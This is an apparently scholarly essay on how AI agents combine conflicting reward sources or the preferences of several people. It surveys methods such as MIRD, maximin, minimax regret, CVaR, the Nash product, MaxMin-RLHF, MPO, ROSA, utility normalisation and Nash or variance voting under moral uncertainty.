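Methods that include the feature-by-feature mixes meet at most the weak version of informativeness. The additive method is fairly informative but meets none of the other requirements, because it produces a single reward function and so leaves the agent with no uncertainty. The Gaussian method is another application of Bayes' rule. With the settings Krasheninnikov and colleagues use, it gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.71, whether the two sources agree perfectly or contradict each other completely.

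### Flour, dough, cake and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the seven methods in a small grid world with a kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. Its planning includes the penalty, described in the previous section, for closing off options. The researchers ran each qualitative test with five random seeds.

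In the first test, one source gave cake a weight of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, while the other gave cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. MIRD and the averages of the two rewards led the agent to make dough and stop, since both cake and toast need dough. MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method, uniform points and the averages of the mixes led it to leave the flour unused. These methods all give some probability to a reward function that takes the zero for cake from one source and the zero for toast from the other, so that only pasta has any value.

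The two accounts of the additive method's result differ on whether the agent stops at dough or goes on to make cake or toast. The second outcome seems more likely, because an agent that is certain of its reward has no reason to stop halfway.

Whether stopping at dough is a success depends on which requirement matters more. The agent should keep pasta possible if the sources may have got individual weights wrong, but it should make the dough if they are right that the woman wants either cake or toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count the same run as a failure under the first requirement and a success under the third, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off without showing which method is better.

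In the second test, both sources favoured cake. One was a reward function that gave cake a weight of 1. The agent inferred the other from the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake that somebody had presumably wanted. This inferred reward function gave cake a weight of about 0.1. Six of the methods led the agent to bake another cake. The Gaussian method didn't, because its distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a chance of about 22% that cake had negative value.

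The third test measured balance. One source gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The experimenters also varied the strength of the penalty for closing off options. The right behaviour was to make dough and wait. The additive method always led to toast. The difference in weights affected MIRD and MIRD-IF least, because they compare the behaviour that each reward produces, and a small reward for cake can still lead an agent to make cake. But they sometimes led the agent to do nothing. When all the simulated runs ended in toast, the inferred reward function could give cake and dough negative values, which discouraged the agent from making dough. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF, because two of MIRD-IF's four feature-by-feature mixes favour toast and only one favours cake.

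The additive method lets the designer choose how much each source counts, so it might have done better in this test with a different weight. The tests used a tiny world with known rules, and most of the input rewards were written by hand to bring out particular differences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test how well the distributions help an agent choose questions, although that was one of their two reasons for wanting them. MIRD has to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for every sample, which may be too slow in a realistic environment.

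### When other sources compensate

Recent work has mostly returned to multiplying probabilities, with more sources of evidence and better models of each. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) train a single reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. They then corrupt the feedback, for instance by making people's choices noisier than the model assumes. They score the resulting policy on a scale where 0 is no better than acting at random and 100 is about as good as a policy trained on the true reward.

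| Corrupted source | First grid world | Second grid world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signals | 100 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 |
| All four | 43 | 50 |

The other sources made up for most of the damage unless the demonstrations were corrupted. A model trained only on corrupted demonstrations did even worse, with scores of 15 and 10. The scores are averages of ten runs with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The feedback was also simulated, and Baur and colleagues note that real people's mistakes may be more systematic.

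Baur and colleagues also give some evidence against combining sources after training. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback and combined them as an ensemble. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately trained models in a similar way, the average scored 55 and 47 in two grid worlds where the joint model scored 100 and 95. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the separate models' different scales, which also made the additive method favour toast in the kitchen.

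### From two sources to two people

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes conflict between sources of reward information as closely related to disagreement between the people who label data. The same mathematics applies to both, because the two input rewards can be Alice's and Bob's. But the café assistant hedges because at least one of its sources is misleading, whereas Alice's and Bob's reward functions may both be right.

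This makes Theorem 2 much weaker. If the true reward is Alice's, her worst case is the lower of what she gets when the agent follows her reward and what she gets when it follows Bob's. With plans X and Y, that is 0, and Bob's guarantee is also 0. The theorem guarantees Alice no more than she would get if the agent ignored her completely, so it doesn't guarantee a compromise.

On average, MIRD treats them more evenly. If the distribution of b is symmetric, each can expect a return of about 5, the same as from a coin toss between X and Y. The experiments used a distribution that favours extreme values of b, so about one draw in five would give Alice less than a tenth of the assistant's time.

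MIRD can also miss the best compromise. By Theorem 1, its returns lie on the line between X and Y, so Alice's and Bob's returns add up to about 10. In the main example, plan Z, which equal fixed weights would select, gives them a total of 12. In the variant, the line is the frontier, so MIRD loses nothing.

The strong version of informativeness causes a related problem. Suppose plans X and Y each finish one person's job, while Z leaves both jobs unfinished. If finished jobs count as a feature, the strong version requires the assistant always to finish one, which rules out Z. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a similar example to show that the additive method isn't strongly informative. This is a fair criticism when the rewards are guesses about what one person wants, but when they belong to two people, the additive method picks the compromise that gives them the most in total.

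The feature-by-feature mixes make even less sense for two people. Suppose Alice values cake at 3 and pasta at 1, and Bob values toast at 3 and pasta at 1. The mix in which only pasta has value matches neither person's values. A coin toss between cake and toast is worth 1.5 to each of them on average, while pasta is worth 1, so an assistant that can toss coins has no reason to save the flour for pasta.

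Methods that let several sources of feedback correct each other carry a different risk when the sources represent people with conflicting goals. Baur and colleagues assume that all the feedback reflects one shared reward function. If three of the four sources came from Alice and one from Bob, a model built on that assumption could treat Bob's wishes as an error.

Inferring each person's reward function separately is therefore safer, as it was when Alice and Bob kept repeating what they wanted. But this doesn't remove every effect of misspecification. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if a demonstrator's choices are twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward function with every number doubled. This is harmless with one principal. But suppose the assistant assumes that Alice and Bob are equally consistent,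 and Bob is twice as consistent as it thinks. It will value Y at 20 for Bob and Z at 12. With equal weights, Y then scores 20 in total and Z scores 18, so Bob gets the whole day because his choices are more consistent than the assistant assumed.

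## Caution about which reward is right

An assistant that maximises its average return relies heavily on its credences. If it gives Alice's reward function a credence of 0.7 in the main example, it spends the whole day on her work, and the day is wasted if Bob's was the right one. The robots that avoided lava did so because they judged each route by the worst reward they considered plausible. This is one of several cautious decision rules that often lead to a compromise where fixed weights would not.

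### Four cautious rules

The maximin policy is the one with the highest worst-case return across the candidate reward functions. In the main example, that is Z, which is worth 6 whether Alice's reward or Bob's is right. In the variant, where Z is worth 4, it is the coin toss between X and Y, which is worth 5 under either reward.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best the assistant could have done. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) define a policy's regret under one reward function as the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. A policy's maximum regret is its highest regret under any candidate reward function, and minimax regret picks the policy with the lowest maximum. Z falls 4 short of the best plan for Alice and 4 short of the best plan for Bob, so whichever reward is right, no other policy would have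 been more than 4 better.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share of cases, and the designer chooses the share. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to uncertainty about rewards. If J is a policy's return, which depends on the unknown reward function, and q is the share, then

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − J)] / q ).

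With equal credences, plan X is worth 0 in half the cases and 10 in the other half. The worst three-quarters of cases include all the zeros and half the tens, so their average is about 3.3. At σ = 10, the formula gives the same value, 10 − 5/0.75 ≈ 3.3. CVaR is the ordinary average at q = 100%. With two equally likely candidates, it is the same as maximin for any q up to 50%.

The Nash product can also serve as a cautious rule, because a policy scores badly if any of its returns is near zero. Cousins (2024) describes a weighted version in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, which raises each return to the power of its weight before multiplying them. Credences can serve as the weights.

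| Policy | Worst return | Maximum regret | CVaR, worst 75% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Z, main example | 6 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| Z, variant | 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

All four rules choose Z in the main example and the coin toss in the variant. Averaging leaves a tie in the variant, which CVaR breaks with any share below 100%.

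The rules differ once the assistant thinks one person's reward is more likely to be right. Suppose its credence in Alice's reward is 0.7. Maximin and minimax regret ignore credences, so their choices stay the same. In the main example, CVaR picks Z over X only if it averages over less than the worst 75% of outcomes. In the variant, the weighted product makes the assistant choose X with a probability of 70%, while fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would make it choose X every time.

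They also differ when one person has more at stake. Suppose Y is worth 16 rather than 10 to Bob in the variant, and the credences are equal again.

| Rule | Chance of X | Alice's return | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Minimax regret | 38% | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Nash product | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Maximin | 62% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Maximin gives Bob less of the assistant's time than before, because each hour now helps him more and he reaches Alice's level sooner. Minimax regret gives him more, because he has more to lose. CVaR matches maximin for shares below 81% and the average for larger shares.

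### The worst reward and the worst-off person

Imagine two engineers. One builds an assistant that is unsure whether to serve Alice or Bob, and wants to guard against the worse possibility. The other builds an assistant that serves both, and wants to protect whichever of them does worse. Each has to find the policy π that maximises

min( J_A(π), J_B(π) ),

so they end up with the same assistant.

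Cousins builds a family of welfare functions on this connection. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a society's rules without knowing who in it they will be. In his version, a "Dæmon" designs a world and a hostile "Angel" then decides which inhabitant the Dæmon becomes. The Angel will pick whoever is worst off, so the Dæmon does best by making that person as well off as possible. If the Angel has less freedom to choose, the resulting rules favour the worst-off less strongly. If the Angel has no freedom, the Dæmon maximises a fixed weighted sum of the inhabitants' welfare.

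CVaR corresponds to an Angel that can shift weight towards the worse-off person, but can give no one more weight than their credence divided by the share. With equal credences and a share of 75%, the limit is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. Plan X therefore scores two-thirds of 0 plus one-third of 10, which is the 3.3 in the table. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) proves a general version of this result, that under broad conditions a risk-averse planner acts as if judging each policy by the least favourable probability distribution in some neighbourhood of a benchmark. Conversely, *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) treats a preference for fairness as risk aversion about which person one will turn out to be, and infinite risk aversion gives Rawls's rule.

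The two engineers need different justifications, though, because randomising is easier to defend as a way to be fair to two people than as a way to hedge between two guesses about one. Suppose an assistant at a café thinks a woman is equally likely to want cake or toast, and it can't ask. It has an even chance of being right whether it always orders cake or tosses a coin. By its own credences the toss makes no difference to her, and it helps only if those credences may be wrong. But when Alice and Bob both want help, Diamond's point applies, because a toss gives Bob a chance that X doesn't.

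Cousins also stresses that robustness and fairness are related but distinct. The maximin rule follows from a fairness principle that doesn't involve uncertainty. Under this principle, a small enough transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is always an improvement, however much of it is lost on the way. Few people would accept this when the loss is large, and the principle is one source of the objections to maximin below.

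### Weights that the problem determines

A maximin assistant's policy always maximises some weighted sum of the two returns, even though the assistant seems to have no weights. The proof takes four steps.

1. A weighted average of two numbers can't be lower than both of them, and it equals the lower one when that number has all the weight. So the lower of J_A(π) and J_B(π) is the smallest value that w·J_A(π) + (1 − w)·J_B(π) takes for any w from 0 to 1.
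2. The highest guaranteed return, V, is therefore the maximum over policies of the minimum over w of that sum.
3. The assistant can mix policies at random, and the sum is linear both in the mixing probabilities and in w. Under these conditions John von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order to be reversed, so V is also the minimum over w of the maximum over policies.
4. Let w* be the weight that achieves this minimum. No policy scores more than V at w*. The maximin policy gives each person at least V, so it scores at least V at w*. It is therefore one of the policies that maximise the sum with weight w*.

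The weight w* minimises the best achievable weighted sum. In the main example, that sum is the largest of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6. It is smallest for any w from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range in which fixed weights select Z. In the variant, w* is exactly 0.5. If Y is worth 16 to Bob, w* rises to 0.62, which favours Alice.

By the Polytope Lemma, every Pareto-optimal policy has weights that support it. The minimax theorem shows which weights support the maximin policy, and that these depend on the plans available to the assistant. A designer who doesn't yet know those plans can't specify the weights in advance. Knowing the weights isn't always enough either, because in the variant only the maximin rule can break the tie at w* = 0.5.

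*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty removes ties, so the weights on the goals determine a single best policy. *MPO* shows that this policy can be built from models trained on one goal each. The probability it gives a response is proportional to the product of the probabilities those models give that response, each raised to the power of its goal's weight.

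In one test, the goals were positive sentiment and brevity in film reviews, and the weight on sentiment settled at 0.386. In another, the goals were to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and with a weak penalty, maximin's weight on humour fell to about zero. Humour still counted, but the model trained to be harmless was already funny enough without any weight on humour.

### Planning when rewards are uncertain

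Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to decide what to ask the user. Their planner starts with only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It computes the policy with the lowest maximum regret, asks the user whether one of these rewards is above the midpoint of its range, and then recomputes the policy. To choose the question, it multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, takes that action in that state.

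They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions were enough to find a policy that was certain to be optimal, and the policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50. Most of the rewards were still very uncertain by then, and the total width of their ranges had fallen only to 67.8% of its original value. A planner that always asked about the widest range cut the total to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

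After the first few questions, the minimax-regret planner asked more useful questions than the maximin planners and so achieved a higher guaranteed return, even though guaranteed return is what maximin planners maximise. In a second test, a system had to share computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The minimax-regret planner asked questions about 12% of the combinations and brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, while the maximin planner asked questions about 68%. The simulated users always answered correctly, and exact calculations were feasible only for small problems.

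Brown and colleagues start from a posterior over reward functions instead of bounds. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ runs from 0 for full caution to 1 for none. It represents the posterior by a list of sampled reward functions, which makes the problem a linear programme that standard software solves quickly.

Their first test concerned a factory deciding when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving old parts in place is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and did so with some probability in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ gave a much better CVaR, here the average over the worst 1% of cases, for a slightly lower average return. Randomising is practical here because a factory with many machines can service a fraction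 of them.

In the second test, a robot saw one demonstration that avoided red squares but didn't show how bad they were. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, an earlier maximin method, and with a method that ignores risk. BROIL did better than both on average return and on CVaR when it measured each policy against the demonstrator's performance. LPAL never entered a red square, but it tried to match the demonstration so exactly that it sometimes took a long time to finish. Both tests used tiny environments. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts BROIL to policies trained step by step. The resulting agent can copy the demonstrator where it is unsure about the reward and try to do better where it is confident.

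### Language models for groups that disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought maximin to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method sorts users into groups with similar preferences and learns a reward model for each group. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest return and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model from 2023, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Each of the three datasets had two groups of users who wanted different kinds of response. On the first dataset, the MaxMin model's responses beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, with ten users from the first group for every one from the second, scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The larger group lost very little under MaxMin, since no single-reward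 model beat it by more than about one point for that group on any of the three datasets.

These results don't show that the improvement came from maximin. The single-reward models neither learned the groups' preferences separately nor protected the worse-off group, and either difference could explain the gap. Including a model that learned both rewards and added them would have separated the two effects. The comparison also used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

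Wang and colleagues later came closer to the missing comparison by testing MaxMin-RLHF and their own method against Reward Soups on their three goals. Reward Soups combines single-goal models using equal fixed weights. The figures are percentage win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The averages across the three goals are calculated from their results.

| Method | Weak penalty: lowest goal | Weak penalty: average | Strong penalty: lowest goal | Strong penalty: average |
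|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups (equal weights) | 44.8 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than equal weights on its own criterion, and clearly worse with a strong penalty. MPO has the same goal and did best on it, which suggests that the problem was MaxMin-RLHF's training rather than maximin itself. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because only MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models.

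Unlike those two studies, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) deals with groups about whom the developer knows different amounts. Its method works out which reward functions are plausible given each party's comparisons, then judges a policy by a pessimistic estimate of welfare within that range. Welfare can be the sum, the minimum or the product of the parties' rewards. Suppose the assistant estimates that Z is worth 6 to both Alice and Bob, but Bob has answered so few questions that it might be worth only 3 to him. If the values of X and Y are well known, a pessimistic maximin assistant tosses a coin between X and Y, because that gives each party at least 5 on average, while Z might give Bob only 3. The assistant therefore tends to avoid plans about which someone has said little.

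Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one if the data covers the relevant options and people answer honestly. They motivate the approach with two equal groups and three options, worth 1, ½ and 0 to one group and 0, ½ and 1 to the other. They say that the minimum and the product select the middle option, which is true if the system must pick a single option. If it can randomize, a coin toss between the extremes also gives each group ½ on average, so it ties with the middle option under both rules. This case is equivalent to making Z worth 5 to each person, exactly between the main example and the variant.

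### Variety instead of compromise

Reward uncertainty can also lead a model to offer several different responses. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call ROSA. They draw a reward function at random, have the model produce n responses, and score the set by its best response under that function. They then average these scores over reward functions.

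In the variant with two draws and equal credences, an assistant that always proposes X scores 10 under Alice's reward and 0 under Bob's, an average of 5. If it tosses a coin for each proposal, X and Y each have a three-quarters chance of coming up at least once, so the average is 7.5. Tossing a coin is therefore better than always proposing X, although both have the same average return on a single draw. If the credence in Alice's reward is 0.7, the best policy with two draws proposes X 70% of the time.

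The main example shows how this score differs from the other rules. With two draws, its best policy proposes X and Y 40% of the time each and Z 20%. A single draw from this policy is worth 5.2 to each person on average, while Z is worth 6. ROSA is therefore better suited to cases where each user can pick from several drafts than to a day's work that Alice and Bob have to share.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested ROSA on a small model with two opposite reward functions. One rewarded the model for producing an odd number when the last number in the prompt was odd and an even number when it was even, and the other rewarded the reverse. Ordinary training made no progress because the average reward was always zero, but ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer. In a second test, four reward functions favoured correct mathematical answers of different lengths. Ordinary training led mostly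 to answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four lengths without losing accuracy.

### When one reward outweighs the rest

Under maximin, a single candidate reward function can determine the choice, even if little is at stake under that function. Suppose the assistant in the main example also considers a third reward function, under which X and Y are worth 2 and Z is worth 1. The worst return from Z is now 1 and the worst return from the coin toss is 2, so maximin selects the coin toss instead of Z. Alice and Bob each lose 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1 under the third function.

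A third experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen in training. Eight automated judges marked a model's answers to mathematics problems, and only six, three or one of them had the right answer. Two of the methods compared were pessimistic: one rewarded each answer by the lowest of the eight marks, and the other by the average minus the standard deviation. ROSA worked better than both when judges were unreliable. This is probably because, when judges mark against different answers, no answer can match them all, so the lowest mark is always zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

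This objection has good replies when the rewards are uncertain. In the example with the third reward function, minimax regret still chooses Z, because Z falls only 1 short of the best plan under that function. CVaR limits the influence of unlikely candidates. If the third reward function has a credence of 1% and the share is 50%, its weight can't exceed 2%.

The problem is harder when the extreme case is a person. Suppose the assistant's work is worth a fifth as much to Bob as before, so that he gets 2 from Y and 1.2 from Z, while Alice still gets 10 from X and 6 from Z. Maximin now chooses Y 71% of the time and Z otherwise, which gives each of them about 1.8. Compared with always choosing Z, Alice loses 4.2 so that Bob can gain 0.6. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward is always the lowest, maximin largely ignores the others, and they put all the rewards on a common scale first.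 The Nash product would keep Z, because the units of Bob's reward don't affect it. But a designer can't dismiss Bob as an unlikely hypothesis, and if he really benefits less from everything, some people will think he should come first.

### What caution costs on average

With a credence of 0.7 in Alice's reward, choosing Z instead of X lowers the average return from 7 to 6. MPO made a similar trade-off when the penalty was weak, raising the lowest win rate by 1.5 points and lowering the average by 2.3 compared with equal weights. With a strong penalty both figures rose, so the average doesn't have to fall in practice, where training rarely finds the best policy for either criterion.

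Harsanyi and the philosopher Robert Nozick both criticised Rawls. According to Cousins, Nozick objected that the theory is too averse to risk. The usual reply is to be less cautious. How much caution is sensible depends on the task. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that detects a strange object on the road, which should slow down or change lanes, and a vacuum cleaner that comes across a new pattern on the floor, which can carry on.

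Designers also have to be careful about combining strong caution with priorities. Ding and colleagues prove that when ρ is low enough and a single allocation maximises the lowest utility, their method for collecting feedback picks that allocation whatever people's weights are. An assistant that was cautious enough would likewise ignore a contract that gave Alice priority.

### After the coin lands

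A remaining objection is that a coin toss is fair only until the coin lands. In the game Cousins describes, randomising helps only because the Angel knows the probabilities the Dæmon has chosen but not the result of the draw. If the Angel could see how the coin had landed, it would always pick the loser, the toss would be worth 0, and Z would be the best choice in the variant, at 4. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, in general, if a welfare function applies to each outcome separately, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise.

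A designer can avoid the problem by judging each outcome separately, but ruling out lotteries doesn't always prevent complaints. Suppose three people share an assistant and rank three plans from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Whichever plan the assistant picks, two of the three people would prefer the same other plan. For preferences like these, Zhong and colleagues use a von Neumann winner, a lottery that does at least as well as any alternative in a head-to-head vote, on average over the draw. Here it gives each plan a one-third chance. Two people will still prefer the same other plan to the one drawn, as they would if the assistant had chosen without a lottery.

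## Rewards with no common scale

Suppose all of Bob's rewards in the main example are ten times larger. Plan Y is worth 100 to him, plan Z is worth 60 and plan X is still worth 0. He ranks the plans as before and would accept the same gambles. But an assistant that adds up the rewards now scores X at 10, Z at 66 and Y at 100, so it abandons the compromise and spends the whole day on Bob's work.

A maximin assistant errs in the other direction and gives Alice most of its time. Maximizing the Nash product still selects Z because the result doesn't depend on the units of reward.

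The assistant that adds up rewards is right to switch to Y if Bob really has ten times as much at stake as Alice, but wrong if his numbers are larger only because it learned them by a different method. Bob's choices look the same in both cases, so the assistant can't use them to tell which is true. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right, because two theories may measure the value of actions in unrelated units.

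### Range and variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) studies rules that rescale everyone's numbers before adding them. The best-known rule is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Alice then values X at 1, Z at 0.6 and Y at 0, while Bob values Y at 1, Z at 0.6 and X at 0. The total is 1.2 for Z and 1 for each of the others, whatever units the original numbers were in.

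Variance normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour, subtracts each person's average from their numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around that average. Alice's numbers of 10, 0 and 6 have an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 4.11, so they become 1.14 for X, −1.30 for Y and 0.16 for Z. Normalising Bob's numbers the same way and adding them to Alice's gives totals of 0.32 for Z and −0.16 each for X and Y.

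The two rules can disagree when people's values are spread differently across the options. Suppose there are ten plans. Alice values five of them at 1 and five at 0. Bob values one at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. The assistant has to choose between a plan that Alice values at 1 and Bob at 0.5, and a plan that Alice values at 0 and Bob at 1. Under range normalisation, Alice would lose 1 and Bob would gain 0.5 if the assistant switched from the first plan to the second, so it chooses the first. Under variance normalisation, Alice would lose 2 and Bob would gain 2.24 from the same switch, so the assistant chooses the second.

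Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think range normalisation gives too much influence to anyone who, like Alice, sorts everything into good and bad. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and whose best is ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad under the first theory as the difference between the best and worst outcomes under the second. Saving her family is a tiny part of that difference, so Sophie has to tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

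Other simple rules have worse problems. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one should equalise the distance from worst to best rather than, say, from average to best. Suppose one person values nine plans at 1 and one at 0, and another values nine at 0 and one at 1. Their preferences are mirror images, but the distance from average to best is 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second. Equalising these distances would therefore give the first person nine times as much weight as the second.

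Another way to set a common scale is to find a case where both parties agree on the stakes, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on which case is chosen. Total utilitarianism aims for the most well-being overall, and average utilitarianism for the most per person. If the two theories agree on the stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total theory determines almost every real decision about population size, even if the agent thinks it is probably false. If they agree in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average theory determines these decisions instead.

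### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge each rule by a principle of equal say: theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They make the principle precise in two ways.

One argument is geometric. It represents a person's values for the plans as a list of numbers. Someone who didn't care what the assistant did would have a flat list, with the same number throughout, and no influence on the choice. The further a person's list is from the nearest flat one, the more influence that person has. If distance is measured in a straight line, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. But if distance means the largest gap between corresponding numbers in the two lists, the same argument supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance more natural, but don't think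 the argument is decisive.

The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote changes the result of an election. Suppose the assistant gives Alice slightly more weight. This changes its choice between two plans only if they were almost tied, and the chance of that change is proportional to the difference in value between the plans for Alice. When the choice changes, she gains that difference, so her expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference over all pairs of plans is twice the variance. If only the chance of changing the result mattered, and not how much Alice gained, the argument would support equalising the average difference instead.

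The second argument seems stronger, because people care more about winning important decisions than unimportant ones. But equal variance doesn't rule out results like Sophie's, because the fewer options a prohibition covers, the more it counts against each of them. If a theory prohibits one option in a hundred and ranks the rest equally, variance normalisation puts that option ten standard deviations below the others. If the theory prohibited half the options, they would be only two standard deviations below the rest.

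Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. This objection does not apply to giving Alice and Bob equal say, because they are people. The harder question in their case is whether equal say is fair when one of them needs more help.

The answer depends partly on whether the assistant rescales the numbers separately for each decision or once for all decisions. Suppose the gap between X and Y is worth 10 to Alice on an ordinary day and 100 on the day before a deadline. An assistant that rescales every day treats the two days alike, while one that rescales over the whole year keeps the tenfold difference, so Alice has more influence before the deadline and less at other times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this broader approach, although it is harder to apply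 because the assistant needs some idea of all the decisions that might come up.

Rescaling separately for each decision can also lead to cycles. When there are only two options, rescaling gives everyone an equal vote, so the majority wins. Of the three people in the earlier example, who each rank plans A, B and C differently, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Ethical theories as the parties

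Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied these ideas to agents that make a series of decisions. The parties in their model are ethical theories, each with a reward function and a credence that the designer sets. Their main examples are utilitarianism, which here counts everyone who comes to harm, and deontology, which here counts only harm that the agent causes.

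If an agent maximises the credence-weighted sum of the two rewards, its choices depend on arbitrary units. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Diverting it scores −1 under deontology and doing nothing scores 0. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if more than two people are in danger. If the designer writes −10 instead of −1, which expresses the same preference, the agent diverts it only if more than eleven people are in danger.

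Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want theories to have "proportional say", meaning influence that depends on their credences and not on the scale of their rewards. They test two voting methods meant to achieve this on a double trolley problem with three options. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley. It can switch the trolley to a side track, where it hits two people. Or it can do nothing. Pushing is best under utilitarianism and doing nothing is best under deontology. Switching is second best under both if more than two people are in danger.

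### Nash voting

In Nash voting, every theory starts with the same budget of votes. At each step, it can use any part of its remaining budget to vote for or against each action, and the votes it uses are deducted. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman train a separate learner to cast each theory's votes. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing strategy alone, and is unrelated to the Nash product.

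Credences scale the votes, not the budgets, which matters if each additional vote uses more of a theory's budget than the last. Suppose instead that budgets were proportional to credence, and that a vote of size v used v² of the budget. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 60%, could cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77, which beats deontology's √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if a philosopher divided deontology into two versions with 20% each, the two versions could cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 between them and win, although nobody's moral views had changed. Scaling the votes prevents this.

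Nash voting ignores how much is at stake in a single decision. Each theory puts its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins, whether two or ten people are in danger. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent also never chose to switch the trolley in the double trolley problem. A theory with 51% credence can put its entire budget behind pushing the man, and a theory with 49% can't outvote it.

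Both problems became less severe when voters knew less about what was coming. When the agent faced two classic trolley problems in a row, with an unknown number of people in the second, theories sometimes saved their votes in case the second mattered more. And when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voters without a fixed opponent, the agent sometimes chose to switch in the double trolley problem. A real assistant makes many decisions and can't foresee them all, so Nash voting may work better in practice than in a single dilemma. But training was often unstable, and it never became stable with two double trolley problems in a row. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that one theory might create crises to make another use up its voting budget.

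### Variance voting

Variance voting removes the scope for tactics by computing each theory's votes directly from its preferences. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its compromise policy. Let μ_i(s) be the average of Q_i(s, a) over the available actions, and C_i the theory's credence. The agent takes the action that maximises

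Σ C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε),

where the sum runs over theories. Here σ_i² is the variance of the theory's values across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

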